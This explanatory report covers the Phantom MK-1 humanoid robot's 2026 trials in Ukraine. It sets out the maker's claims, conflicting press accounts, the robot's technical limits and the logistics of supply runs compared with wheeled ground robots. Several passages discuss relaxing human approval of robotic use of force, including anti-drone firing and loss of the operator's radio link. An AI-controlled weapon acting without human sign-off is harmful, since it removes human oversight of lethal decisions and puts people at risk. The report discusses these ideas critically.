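# The Phantom MK-1 humanoid robot in Ukraine, 2026: what it did, where it fell short and what its maker changed

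## The Phantom MK-1 and the war it was sent to

The Phantom MK-1 is a humanoid robot for factories and armies. Its maker, Foundation Future Industries, is a young San Francisco company that some reports call Foundation Robotics. In February 2026 the company sent two to Ukraine, where they took part in tests of scouting and carrying supplies. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre, according to The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots*.

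Ukraine already had many ground robots before the Phantoms arrived, but these were uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks, often called UGVs (unmanned ground vehicles). Some carry supplies and some carry guns. In late January 2026 three Russian soldiers came out of a building and surrendered to an armed one, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), a reprint of TIME's March cover story. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* attributes the success of such vehicles to their being simple, cheap and expendable. A machine that has to balance on two feet is at a disadvantage in all three respects. Foundation counters that armies already own equipment made for human bodies. A robot with hands could in principle use the same guns and vehicles as a soldier, and one with legs could get into low bunkers that drones can't reach.

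### Foundation and its backers

Sankaet Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and Arjun Sethi started Foundation in the spring of 2024. Pathak, the chief executive, came from Synapse, a fintech firm that supplied banking services to other companies. Synapse went bankrupt that year, and more than 100,000 customers lost access to $265 million at its partner banks, according to *Robot-Soldier Startup Foundation Erupts in Founder Lawsuit* (Faisal, 2026). LeBlanc spent 14 years in the US Marine Corps and later co-founded another robot maker, Cobalt Robotics. Sethi ran Tribe Capital, the venture firm that led Foundation's $11 million first funding round in August 2024, according to Sacra's investor profile, *Foundation*.

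The company's name alludes to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. Pathak appeals to the second part of that law when he argues, in *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), that armed robots will eventually help to protect people.

Foundation had a walking robot to send to Ukraine when it was less than two years old, partly because it had bought existing technology. WIRED reported that a few months after its founding, the company acquired Boardwalk Robotics, which had worked closely with the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a non-profit with a long record in humanoids. Some of Foundation's core technology came from an IHMC spin-out that it bought, according to Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*, a reprint of a BBC report.

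The figure most often cited about Foundation, $24 million in research contracts with the US Army, Navy and Air Force, also stems from the Boardwalk purchase. In April 2026 Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* presented the sum as a single contract that Foundation had recently secured. When WIRED asked for details, the company described two contracts inherited from Boardwalk and three that came through IHMC. It did not appear to have won any new government money on its own. One of the inherited contracts, from the Air Force, was worth about $1.8 million, according to The Next Web.

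The contracts pay for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling, and are not orders for robots. One is a Phase 3 contract under SBIR, a federal program for research by small businesses. This in effect makes Foundation an approved military vendor, which matters for later sales.

Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor in Foundation and its chief strategy adviser. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren has called the contracts "corruption in plain sight". A company spokesperson told CNBC that Trump had invested before he became an adviser, and that he and Foundation both want to bring manufacturing back to the United States.

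There are reasons to be careful with Foundation's own figures. In June 2024 CNBC reported that the company had been raising money by claiming that General Motors had committed to invest and had placed a $300 million order. GM denied both claims, and LeBlanc said he was "embarrassed" that the fundraising material existed. Faisal reports that Pathak dismissed LeBlanc on 25 November 2026, after LeBlanc had pressed him to repay a $4.6 million loan from the company. LeBlanc sued the following week, calling Pathak a "serial fraudster" in his complaint, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages* (2026). Foundation said in a press release that it had dismissed him for cause after an internal investigation. No court has ruled on any of this. Sethi has also left, so Pathak is the only remaining founder. Pathak and LeBlanc, now opponents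 in the lawsuit, told reporters most of what the public knows about the robots in Ukraine.

### The machine

The MK-1 weighs 80 kg and is about 1.75 m tall, although Foundation lists 1.8 m on its website. Its top walking speed is 1.7 metres per second (6 km/h), a brisk walk for a person. Its black body is made of steel and plastic, with a tinted visor in place of a face. The upper torso holds the computers, batteries and sensors, and the lower half holds the balance system and leg drives, according to Assembly Magazine's *Start-up Aims to Make Humanoid Robots for Military* (2025).

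Foundation says the MK-1 has 29 degrees of freedom, meaning independent joint motions. An elbow that only bends has one, while a shoulder that swings in every direction has three. Several other listings, including Humanoid.Guide's *Phantom MK1*, a catalogue entry labelled "not verified", give 19, but that figure covers only the upper body. That leaves ten for the rest of the robot, or five per leg if they are all in the legs. The TIME story reports "some 20 motors", which is too few to drive 29 motions separately and may also be an upper-body count. Every motor needs power, and a minor fault can disable one.

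Foundation's website lists the robot's payload, the weight it can carry in addition to its own, as both 40 kg and 20 kg. The likeliest explanation comes from *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on the company, which gives 40 kg as the capacity of the two arms together. That fits Foundation's shoulder torque rating of 119 newton-metres, which is enough to hold about 20 kg at 60 cm from the joint, ignoring the weight of the arm. But Assembly Magazine gives 20 kg (44 lb) as the maximum for the whole robot, and so does Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* in its account of the Ukrainian tests, so 20 kg is the safer figure for the robots that went to the war.

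Foundation advertises the actuator, the motor and gearing that drive a joint, more than any other part of the design. An electric motor spins fast with little torque (turning force), but a knee has to turn slowly with a lot of torque, so the gears between them reduce the speed and increase the torque. Foundation uses cycloidal gears. In a typical cycloidal gear, the motor shaft carries an off-centre cam, which pushes a disc with a wavy edge around the inside of a ring of pins. The ring has one more pin than the disc has waves, so each time the shaft goes round once, the disc rolls along the whole ring and ends up one wave behind where it started. A disc with 20 waves therefore turns once for every 20 turns of the motor and, friction aside, delivers 20 times the torque. Many waves press against pins at the same moment, which in a leg spreads the jolt of each step across the gear instead of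 loading one or two teeth.

Foundation puts the peak torque of its actuators at 160 newton-metres. Its figure for back-driving, when an outside force turns the joint and the gears turn the motor, is more unusual. Many strongly geared machines are almost impossible to back-drive, but Foundation says its actuator needs less than 1 newton-metre. Half a metre from the joint, 1 newton-metre is a push equal to the weight of about 200 grams.

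A joint that yields so easily is safer for people nearby because an arm that bumps into somebody can give way, and Sacra stresses this benefit. It also helps the robot sense the load on the joint. When little force is lost in the gears, the motor's current is a fair measure of that load, and Foundation says its actuators control torque without separate sensors. But such a joint doesn't lock, so holding a crate at chest height, or just standing with bent knees, constantly draws current from a limited battery.

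The MK-1 navigates with cameras and has no lidar, the laser scanner that many robots use to measure distance. The Next Web reports eight cameras, and Hiru News says the ones in the helmet give the robot a 360-degree view. According to Humanoid.Guide, the MK-1 combines autonomy, in which the robot chooses its movements or actions without a person steering each one, with teleoperation, in which a person controls it from a distance. Foundation's control software, Cortex, takes a goal and works out the movements to reach it. In teleoperation, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset that tracks the hands, and the robot mirrors what the operator does, as a reporter found when trying it for CNET's *Humanoid robots going to war*.

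### From the factory to the front

Foundation's first customers were manufacturers. Its robots did jobs such as carrying bumpers in car plants, and by early 2026 the company had trials under way in factories and dockyards from Atlanta to Singapore. 刘 reports the company's claim that the MK-1 helped build more than 24,000 cars in 2025. That figure is hard to interpret because it could include cars for which a robot handed over only a single part, and it doesn't show how often a person had to step in.

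A car plant is also one of the easiest places for a walking robot to work. The floor is flat and dry, there is a socket in the wall, and someone can pick the robot up if it falls. Pathak already had harder work in mind, which a robot could not learn in a factory. In December 2025 he told Assembly Magazine about robots that would keep watch, carry weapons and ammunition to soldiers, and go first into a cave or building where enemy fighters might be hiding.

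So the company wanted the robot used in a war zone. Its founders describe a "feedback loop" in which soldiers use the robot, it fails in ways that nobody in San Francisco foresaw, and the engineers change the next version. "You first have to get them into the hands of customers," Pathak says of new weapons in general in the TIME story. In April he told Semafor that the plan was to "validate this year and scale next year". Foundation also expects what it learns in Ukraine to shape its work for the US military, the larger customer. Two robots are very few for such a loop, though perhaps enough to find the worst faults.

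Ukraine was the obvious place to send the robot, because its forces launch up to 9,000 drones a day and manufacturers from many countries, including Western start-ups, test new weapons there. LeBlanc, who had gone on more than 300 combat missions as a Marine, found what he saw there "really shocking". He describes it as "a complete robot war" with people in support, whereas in Afghanistan, he says, humans were central and machines were extra tools.

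The Independent (Uganda) reports that troops at the front live in dugouts and fortified positions and are acutely vulnerable to drones whenever they go outside. A small camera drone, usually a quadcopter, watches a stretch of ground while its pilot sits under cover some kilometres away. When someone crosses a field or climbs out of a dugout, the pilot passes on the position, and a second drone arrives with an explosive charge. These drones cost so little that using one on a single soldier makes sense. Darkness offers only partial protection, because thermal cameras can detect body heat.

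Soldiers also cannot count on jamming the radio link between drone and pilot, because some Ukrainian quadcopters can now lock on to a target and finish the attack by themselves if the link is lost. Drones have flown through windows to reach people inside.

But soldiers in a dugout still need fresh supplies of food, water, ammunition and charged batteries. A ground robot or a cargo drone can bring these close to a position, but somebody usually has to come out, pick up the load and carry it in, under the same surveillance as anyone else who moves. Foundation calls this task a supply pickup, and the two Phantoms were sent to Ukraine to demonstrate it.

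## What took place in Ukraine, and how it is known

Foundation says the two Phantoms carried supplies indoors at a closed demonstration somewhere in Ukraine in February 2026. Whether they did anything more is harder to establish, partly because reporters have called the same events a demonstration, a test and a deployment.

In a demonstration, a company picks a task it expects its robot to manage and has the robot perform it for an audience, usually possible buyers. In a field test, the robot repeats the task under real conditions while somebody records the results, including failures. In a deployment, a military unit uses the robot for its own purposes, such as carrying water or ammunition that its soldiers need and would have to fetch themselves if the robot failed.

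Ukraine has deployed armed ground robots. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, describes an attack on five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk Oblast. Operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots, so no Ukrainian troops had to approach them.

The published evidence is consistent with a demonstration of the Phantoms. A field test may have followed, since two reports describe testing still under way in May and June, but no results have been published. No published evidence shows that a Ukrainian unit came to rely on the robots.

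### Five accounts, March to July

The first account was Campbell's TIME cover story, *March of the Machines* (2026), published online on 9 March. Campbell had visited Foundation in late February, the month the robots left. In the text that The Independent (Uganda) reprinted, one sentence covers their departure, stating that they went to Ukraine "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support". Campbell also describes what LeBlanc discovered "upon taking Phantom to Ukraine", so LeBlanc apparently travelled with them. The other passages about humanoids at the front concern what they might do. Humanoids "could be invaluable" for resupply and scouting, and Foundation "wants to get Phantoms onto the front line", which suggests that the robots had not got there yet.

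In another interview at about the same time, Pathak confirmed only that the company had explored "pilot activities connected to Ukraine", according to RoboHorizon's *Foundation Robotics Tests Humanoid Bots in Ukraine For 'Defense'* (2026).

Pathak gave the fullest description in April, in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*. Foundation had taken the robots to an undisclosed location for a "closed pilot demonstration" limited to picking up supplies. The aim was to show that a two-legged robot can "carry supplies from outside to inside and avoid a soldier getting shot at". Pathak recalled hearing bombs and losing electricity, and called most of the country "a battlefield as soon as you start going out of Kyiv". That description is too broad to show how far the robots were from any Russian position. He reported "significant interest" afterwards,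 without saying whose, but did not want to "overstate" the pilot.

CNBC published its report on 30 May. Ukrinform's summary says Foundation sent the robots for a "pilot demonstration", but its next sentence refers to "ongoing tests" of logistics in hazardous areas. It adds that the US government backed the tests and Ukrainian officials took part in them. Backing could have meant money, an export permit or simply approval.

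In the BBC's June report, Zoe Corbyn wrote that the Ukrainian military was testing two units. After citing Pathak on the limits of the company's US pilot, she added that "weaponisation is part of the testing in Ukraine".

Pathak then spoke to Euronews for *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026), published on 16 July. Politis' summary of the interview, *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, lists the tasks already tested in Ukraine as moving supplies between indoors and outdoors, and reconnaissance, including mapping the inside of buildings. Népszava's Hungarian summary, *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), also lists clearing buildings, which in military usage means searching them room by room for enemies.

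### Supplies or scouting, one day or several months

TIME and Business Insider disagree about the task, but both could be right if Foundation sent the robots to scout and then showed them doing something easier. In that case, TIME's "initially" refers to the original purpose, and Pathak's "supply pickup" is what the robots did after they arrived.

The Euronews interview is harder to reconcile with Pathak's April account. If the February pilot was solely about supplies, any mapping of interiors must have happened later, in tests he had not mentioned in April. Or he may have been counting deliveries in which the robot carried a box into a building with its cameras running, which is scouting in a sense. The April account deserves the most weight because Pathak, a chief executive with a product to sell, was limiting his own claim.

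The accounts also differ on how long the work lasted. Business Insider describes one event in February, whereas CNBC and the BBC describe testing that was still under way months later. The simplest explanation would be that the robots stayed behind after the demonstration and Ukrainians kept testing them. This would also explain why the people in charge change from Foundation's own team to "Ukrainian officials" and then to the military.

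But months of testing would have required Foundation's engineers to stay in Ukraine or train Ukrainians to maintain the MK-1, which falls over, cannot get up and needs repair. TIME, Business Insider and the BBC do not mention either arrangement. Corbyn may also have said "currently being tested" loosely, to mean that two robots were in the country.

### Were the robots armed?

Of the five accounts, only the BBC's mentions weapons in the Ukrainian tests. Pathak had told Corbyn that the US military pilot programme was limited to handling weapons, not firing them. Corbyn's next clause, on weaponisation in Ukraine, therefore seems to imply that robots there were firing weapons or were about to.

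The rest of the evidence points the other way. In March the headline of Ukranews' *Ukraine receives Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for testing at front* added that they "will not hold weapons yet". In April Pathak described the pilot as only supply pickup. In July, a month after the BBC report, he told Euronews he expected to begin testing weapon options "as early as next year", building on the Ukrainian pilots. The next day WIRED quoted him as saying the company was exploring some "kinetic things" (military jargon for the use of force), according to the news digest in Simplify's *Chief Designer*. In November InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) described the Ukrainian tests as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance, and said armed versions were possible if the US military asked for them.

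The MK-1's hands are another reason to doubt that it fired weapons in Ukraine. Corbyn found them weak and clumsy, and the robot had no proper wrists. Pathak told her that the next set would have wrists that help it fire weapons. It is therefore likely that arming the robots in Ukraine was under consideration, but that neither had fired a shot there by the summer. The familiar pictures of an armed Phantom come from San Francisco, where the robot was photographed for TIME with a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica M-16.

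Foundation's rule is that a person must approve any use of force by an armed robot. TIME reported in March that Pentagon protocols already require this and that Foundation intends to follow them. Pathak told Business Insider that "you need a human to really sign off" before a robot shoots, but he exempted anti-drone guns and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-interception system, because a person would react too slowly. He went further with the BBC, making an exception for firing that might prevent a catastrophic outcome and saying he could imagine situations in which human authorisation is "less critical".

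Pathak's anti-drone exception could matter a great deal in Ukraine, because an anti-drone gun is one of the first weapons a supply robot might carry there. Under the exception, the robot could fire it without human approval. Its software would have to distinguish drones from everything else in the sky and account for where the bullets land.

Jamming creates a second problem, because a distant operator can approve a shot only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the robot must either hold its fire and risk being destroyed, or act alone, as some Ukrainian drones already do. In TIME's cover story, as reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the think tank Defense Priorities, calls this "a slippery slope" because the appeal of removing people from the decision is so strong. Pathak's answers to Business Insider and the BBC don't cover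 a lost link.

### How a supply demonstration became ammunition runs under fire

Most people who have heard of the Phantoms in Ukraine have read one of dozens of retellings, many of which exaggerated the story. Some of the changes are small. On 13 March, Levytska (2026) wrote in *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* that Foundation had "handed over" the robots, where TIME had written only "sent". That evening, Komersant Ukrainian's *The Foundation has donated two military robots to Ukraine* described them as a gift. Ownership matters because if Foundation had only brought the robots to demonstrate them, it could take them home, and the army would not be free to use them as it liked.

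TIME gave reconnaissance as the robots' purpose, but other coverage soon described it as something they had done. Futurism's *Colonel Roboto* said the robots had gone for "frontline reconnaissance duty", and in November, on the same site, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* that they had "reportedly performed reconnaissance duties" at the front. RazomUA's *Phantom MK-1 for the front* said this was "not a promo demonstration" but field tests under real-war conditions. In April, however, Pathak described it as a closed demonstration.

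Defense Mirror's headline, *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*, made the strongest claim, but the article says only that Foundation planned to place robots near the front. The article also presents as a direct quotation from LeBlanc two sentences about bunkers and heat signatures that closely follow Campbell's own paraphrase.

CNBC's report changed similarly as other outlets retold it, starting with the location. CNBC referred to "hazardous areas", which could be anywhere within range of Russian missiles or drones. On the same day, RBC-Ukraine's *Humanoid combat robots enter battlefield trials in Ukraine* (2026) placed the trials "directly on the front lines". EMPR.media's *Startup Linked to Trump’s Son Tests Humanoid Combat Robots in Ukraine*, based on another outlet's summary of CNBC's report, described the machines carrying supplies "in combat zones".

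Particle.news' *Startup Says Humanoid Phantom Robots Were Piloted in Ukraine* lists "ammunition delivery" among the trials the company reported. TIME, Business Insider and the BBC don't mention any ammunition being carried in Ukraine. The most likely source of the claim is Pathak's talk of what future robots might bring to soldiers. Combining these versions would suggest that a robot carried ammunition to positions under fire, which none of the five accounts describes.

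Reports after the BBC's also described the robots as armed. The summary of Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?* (2026) refers to trials of "armed Phantom units" with the US military and in Ukraine. By September, a caption in *军用人形机器人走向战场，“终结者”来临？* (2026), from the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻, described the MK-1 as being on the Ukrainian battlefield and able to scout autonomously and fight with a gun.

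Reference databases also reflect the changing accounts of the robots' work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries of the news. In March, OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine* (2026) recorded "frontline testing in combat and reconnaissance roles". The entry for late May, OECD's *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026), has the robots "performing logistics tasks". The descriptions probably differ because the news stories behind the summaries changed, not because the army moved the Phantoms from fighting to carrying.

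### What is still missing

The public accounts don't identify the place or the Ukrainian unit, if one was involved. They also omit how many times the robots fetched supplies, how far they walked, how many hours they worked and how often they failed. Robotics Press' *$24M for a Humanoid Robot With No Public Reliability Data* likewise criticizes the lack of performance data from Ukraine.

Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the place and the unit, since Russia could attack both, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of runs. Without that number, nobody can judge a success. Even if the robots had completed ten pickups without a fault, that would not show they were reliable enough for soldiers to want to depend on them. A robot that fails one time in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time, so the record could not rule out that failure rate at the usual 95% confidence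 level. Thirty flawless runs would lower the highest plausible failure rate to roughly one in ten.

TIME, Business Insider and the BBC also quote no Ukrainian official or soldier on how the robots performed. The Ukrainian defence site Militarnyi relied on Pathak's remarks to CNBC for its report on the results, *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. InternetUA mentions unnamed "eyewitnesses" who considered the lessons of the tests important for future supply work at the front, but it doesn't say what they witnessed.

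Ukraine has since shown interest in humanoids in general. Brave1, its defence technology accelerator, announced grants for developing humanoid robots for the armed forces, according to *Why Send Humans When You Can Build Droids*, an article on a little-known site. In July, Amir (2026) wrote in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots* that the country might have approved such machines, but expected simpler wheeled designs to win on cost. This agrees with Pathak's "significant interest", but it doesn't show what Ukraine thought of the Phantom, since an army might fund more humanoids either because it liked the MK-1 or because it found the robot inadequate and hoped for something better.

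It is also unclear when the robots left. If the BBC was right, they were still in Ukraine in June. By late November, InternetUA was writing about the tests in the past tense.

So the record depends on Foundation, and mostly on Pathak, who had a strong interest in making it sound good. The Next Web reports that during 2026 the company was seeking $500 million from investors at a valuation of more than $3 billion. Wilkins reports that by 30 October it could not pay its employees on time. This is a reason to trust Pathak's admissions more than his boasts, though it does not make the company's statements false.

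### Was it the first?

Foundation calls the trip the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theatre. Futurism qualified the claim with "as far as we can tell", and eWeek wrote only, in *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*, that it "could represent the first known instance" of a humanoid being evaluated on the war's front lines.

The claim's wording makes it easier to defend. A theatre is the whole area in which a war is fought, so it includes a cellar in a city far behind the lines. "Humanoid" excludes four-legged robots, which 澎湃新闻 reported were already in combat use in Ukraine in small numbers. "Known" allows for the possibility that armies may have tried something similar in secret.

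There is no public evidence that a unit used the robots for its own purposes. If "deployment" only means that Foundation sent them, the claim is probably true. None of the coverage mentions an earlier case, and the nearest Chinese equivalent that 澎湃新闻 describes, a humanoid called Fuxi, waved a baton and shield at a robot conference. The Phantoms are therefore the first humanoids publicly known to have gone to a country at war for military trials. eWeek puts them on the front lines, but Foundation has not disclosed their location.

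### Which faults came to light in Ukraine

Foundation could have discovered the MK-1's main shortcomings, as RBC-Ukraine listed them in June, without going to Ukraine: a payload of 20 kg, poor protection from water and a weak battery. Militarnyi, however, said in its headline that the Ukrainian tests had revealed the robot's "limited suitability".

The Phantom's payload limit was in its specifications, and CNET had filmed the robot falling in October 2025. During TIME's visit in late February, a Phantom crashed to the floor more than once, and the founders didn't flinch. The company already planned to release a successor in April with waterproofing, larger batteries, a higher payload and electronics less prone to short circuits. Engineers can't design all that in the few weeks between the robots' departure and the visit, so they must have known about these faults beforehand. Sacra also lists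 redesigned actuators and a higher payload among the plans for the next model. The company may still have learned something useful in Ukraine about how much each fault matters.

Other criticisms apply to humanoids in general, which are heavy and expensive and need frequent charging. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, argues from Ukraine's experience that wheeled machines keep decisive advantages in cost, endurance and survivability. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at IHMC, told the BBC that autonomous systems can't yet cope with open-ended uncertainty. Soldiers have fooled such systems by turning somersaults or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. These may be better reasons to doubt the idea of using humanoids in war than anything that happened in February, but they come from experience with other machines.

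That leaves few faults that the tests themselves may have exposed. InternetUA attributes a long list to them, but it includes the battery, weather protection and payload, which were due for improvement anyway. The items that look most like lessons from Ukraine are the need for stronger joints and for the robot to be able to get up by itself. Politis likewise reports that the military trials led Foundation to redesign the hardware for rough outdoor use and make it much more tolerant of falls.

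Even here the evidence is indirect, since no one has described a particular fall or broken joint in Ukraine. But a familiar fault would look more serious there, because if a Phantom fell outside a dugout, a soldier would have to go out and lift the 80 kg robot in view of drones.

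## Carrying supplies

A supply pickup is the last stage of a delivery, from the point where a vehicle or cargo drone drops the load to the shelter. That distance may be a few metres or a few dozen, while the journey before it can be a thousand times longer. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New Battlefield Robot Drove, Swam and Hauled Ammo for 40 Km* describes an amphibious ground robot that crossed 40 km of land and water on its first front-line mission. The Phantom MK-1 would take about six and a half hours to walk that far at its top speed, and Foundation didn't take it to Ukraine for that kind of work. The MK-1 has to be better than both the soldier who would otherwise go out and any cheaper way of getting the load closer to the door.

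### One pickup, step by step

The robot starts inside the shelter and has to leave through the entrance, which in a dugout may mean climbing steps or stooping. It then crosses ground damaged by shelling, finds the load and grips it. A crate with rope handles, a plastic-wrapped pack of bottles and a jerrycan each need a different grip, and the MK-1's hands are weak.

Lifting the load makes balancing harder. If an 80 kg robot holds a 20 kg box 40 cm in front of its own centre of mass, their combined centre of mass is 8 cm further forward. A robot standing still topples if that point isn't above its feet, so it has to lean back, and it is more likely to fall if a stone shifts under its toes. A soldier avoids much of this problem by wearing a rucksack. A robot could wear one too, but somebody at the drop point would have to fill it.

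On the way back, the robot needs both hands to carry the box, which may block the helmet cameras' view of the ground just ahead. At a closed door, the robot must put the box down, open the door and pick the box up again, unless a soldier opens the door from inside. It may then have to go down steps it can't see and set the box down gently, which matters if the box contains ammunition.

Foundation says it demonstrated some of this. Pathak described the robots to Business Insider as carrying supplies from outside to inside, which involves walking with a load and crossing a threshold. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* (2026), which draws on CNBC's report, mentions retrieving supplies as well as transporting them, so the robots may also have picked up the loads themselves. Neither article mentions rubble, stairs or a closed door, or whether a person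 steered the robots.

According to Ukrinform, Pathak considers the MK-1's "potential" for supply pickups proved. This is a modest claim, since carrying a box across a level yard and through an open door would be enough to support it.

### What 20 kg amounts to

A full 20-litre jerrycan of water is slightly too heavy for the MK-1, because the water alone weighs 20 kg. A 155 mm artillery shell, at more than 40 kg, and a wounded soldier are both far too heavy. RBC-Ukraine calls the payload "insufficient for meaningful battlefield logistics support". That is a fair criticism of the robot's ability to haul supplies, though it is harsh when applied to a supply pickup, since a soldier running with a box in his arms wouldn't want to carry much more. The main effect of the low limit is that the robot has to make more trips.

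Suppose a position needs 100 kg of water and ammunition, and the drop point is 50 m from the entrance. Carrying 20 kg at a time, the MK-1 would have to make five round trips of 100 m, or 500 m in all. At 1.7 metres per second, it would spend just under five minutes in the open.

That is the best case, because it assumes top speed throughout and no time at the drop point. If the robot moved at half that speed over broken ground and took 30 seconds to find and grip each load, the total would exceed 12 minutes. A soldier jogging at 2.5 metres per second with the same 20 kg loads would be moving in the open for 200 seconds.

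The robot would probably be slower than the person it replaced. Nobody dies if a drone hits it, but if it spends 12 minutes walking back and forth between a pile of boxes and an underground position, any drone pilot watching can see where the entrance is.

A ground robot big enough for the whole 100 kg would have to make the 50 m trip only once. Even at the MK-1's speed, it would get there and back in 59 seconds, a fifth of the MK-1's time. But it couldn't carry the load indoors. If it stopped 5 m from the entrance, a soldier would have to make five round trips of 10 m, which is 20 seconds of jogging plus the time to lift each load.

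In this example, moving the drop point closer removes nine-tenths of the soldier's running time without a humanoid. The MK-1 could remove the remaining 20 seconds. It would be more useful where a ground robot can't get close, for instance because of a trench or a collapsed wall, but a two-legged robot is also more likely to fall there. The successor's higher payload would mean fewer trips but would not change this.

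### Whether the robot spares more people than it exposes

Foundation's case for using the robot to pick up supplies depends on three claims: that soldiers get hit when they go out for supplies, that a humanoid can go instead, and that using one puts fewer people in danger than it keeps out of danger.

The claim about soldiers is well supported. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, says drone observation has made movement near the front line "almost deadly". YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) lists logistics among the tasks in which Ukrainian infantry take their heaviest losses. But neither source gives a figure for the last few metres alone. Soldiers also die while driving supplies forward, changing places with other troops and evacuating the wounded, and a robot that works between a doorway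 and a drop point doesn't protect them during those tasks. Nobody outside the Ukrainian army can say how many lives a robot would save even if it picked up supplies perfectly.

The evidence for the claim that a humanoid can do the job is the February demonstration, in which most of the hard steps were left out, or at least not mentioned.

The claim about exposure is the most doubtful, because a robot creates work for the people around it, and that work can expose them too. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, recommends measuring the success of ground robots by the hours of human exposure they avoid. The same measure suits a humanoid, as long as one subtracts the hours of exposure it causes.

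Someone first has to get the MK-1 to the position. It weighs four times its payload, so a ground robot that carried it forward would have to leave behind 80 kg of supplies. Someone also has to start it and recharge it or change its batteries, which means getting electricity or fresh batteries to the dugout. Soldiers can do most of this under cover, so it takes effort and cargo space more than it endangers them.

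The MK-1 cannot get up after a fall, according to *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, Humanoid Guide's summary of the BBC report. Somebody therefore has to go outside and fetch it.

If the robot fell at the drop point on one trip in seven, recovering it and its load would keep soldiers outside for as long as if they had no robot. In the 50 m example, each trip the robot makes spares a soldier 40 seconds outside. After a fall, two soldiers need 20 seconds to reach it and perhaps 100 seconds to drag it back at half a metre per second, a combined exposure of 240 seconds. One of them must spend another 40 seconds fetching the load. The total is 280 seconds, as long as a soldier would spend outside on seven ordinary trips. The ratio is the same at any distance, because all the times grow in proportion to it. If the robot falls halfway instead, the limit is one fall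 in four trips.

That isn't a demanding standard, and a robot that met it comfortably would be worth having even if it were slow. But a Phantom fell more than once on an indoor floor during a single visit by TIME. Twenty trips in a row without a fall would rule out a fall rate of one in seven trips at the 95% confidence level, but the number of trips in Ukraine is unknown.

Soldiers could also leave a fallen robot where it lies, as they would a broken ground robot. But an MK-1 would be expensive to lose, and it would be lying on the path to the soldiers' door. RBC-Ukraine also warns that its technology could leak if the enemy captured it.

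The MK-1 might also protect soldiers by drawing drone strikes that would otherwise hit them. According to the TIME story reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), its heat signature resembles a human's and may throw off enemy surveillance. On a supply run, however, looking like a soldier could be a disadvantage, because it invites an attack close to the entrance of the shelter where soldiers are.

### What ground robots already do

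Ukraine has plenty of machines for carrying supplies. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the country's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day. They completed 7,511 in January, the month before the Phantoms arrived.

The number of logistics and evacuation missions by Ukraine's ground robots grew steadily in 2026. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's monthly counts, which add up to 24,543 for January to March. The monthly count reached 11,028 in April, 16,664 in June and 25,143 in August. By early September the total for the year was about 112,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026*.

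Farrell explains that units log each successful mission in Delta, the military's battlefield-information software, and earn points that they can spend on equipment. These counts therefore leave out failures, and units have a reason to log everything they can. The counts show how much the robots are used, but not whether a ground robot fails less often than a Phantom.

Farr writes that in the units that use robots most, about 95% of ground-robot tasks involve logistics or evacuation. *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes a battalion commander who said ground robots were handling about 80% of the Third Army Corps' front-line logistics. Farrell reports that drones have effectively barred ordinary vehicles from the "kill zone" near the front, and that almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot unit.

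Ground robots often get hit too. The available figures are for Russian machines and come from Ukraine, whose forces hit them. Ukrainian drone units struck more than 3,000 Russian ground robots between the start of the year and mid-September, and destroyed or disabled more than 500 in August alone, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026).

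Ukraine says that by late November it had struck more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, or about a dozen a day (Vivdych, 2026). Vivdych also gives a separate tally from the General Staff, which is only 3,213 since 2022. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. They may differ because a strike doesn't always destroy a robot, and drones sometimes hit the same one again.

Even the lower tally implies that an army has to treat these machines as consumables. Ukraine says the losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again, so robots keep people out of danger only while the army can replace the ones it loses.

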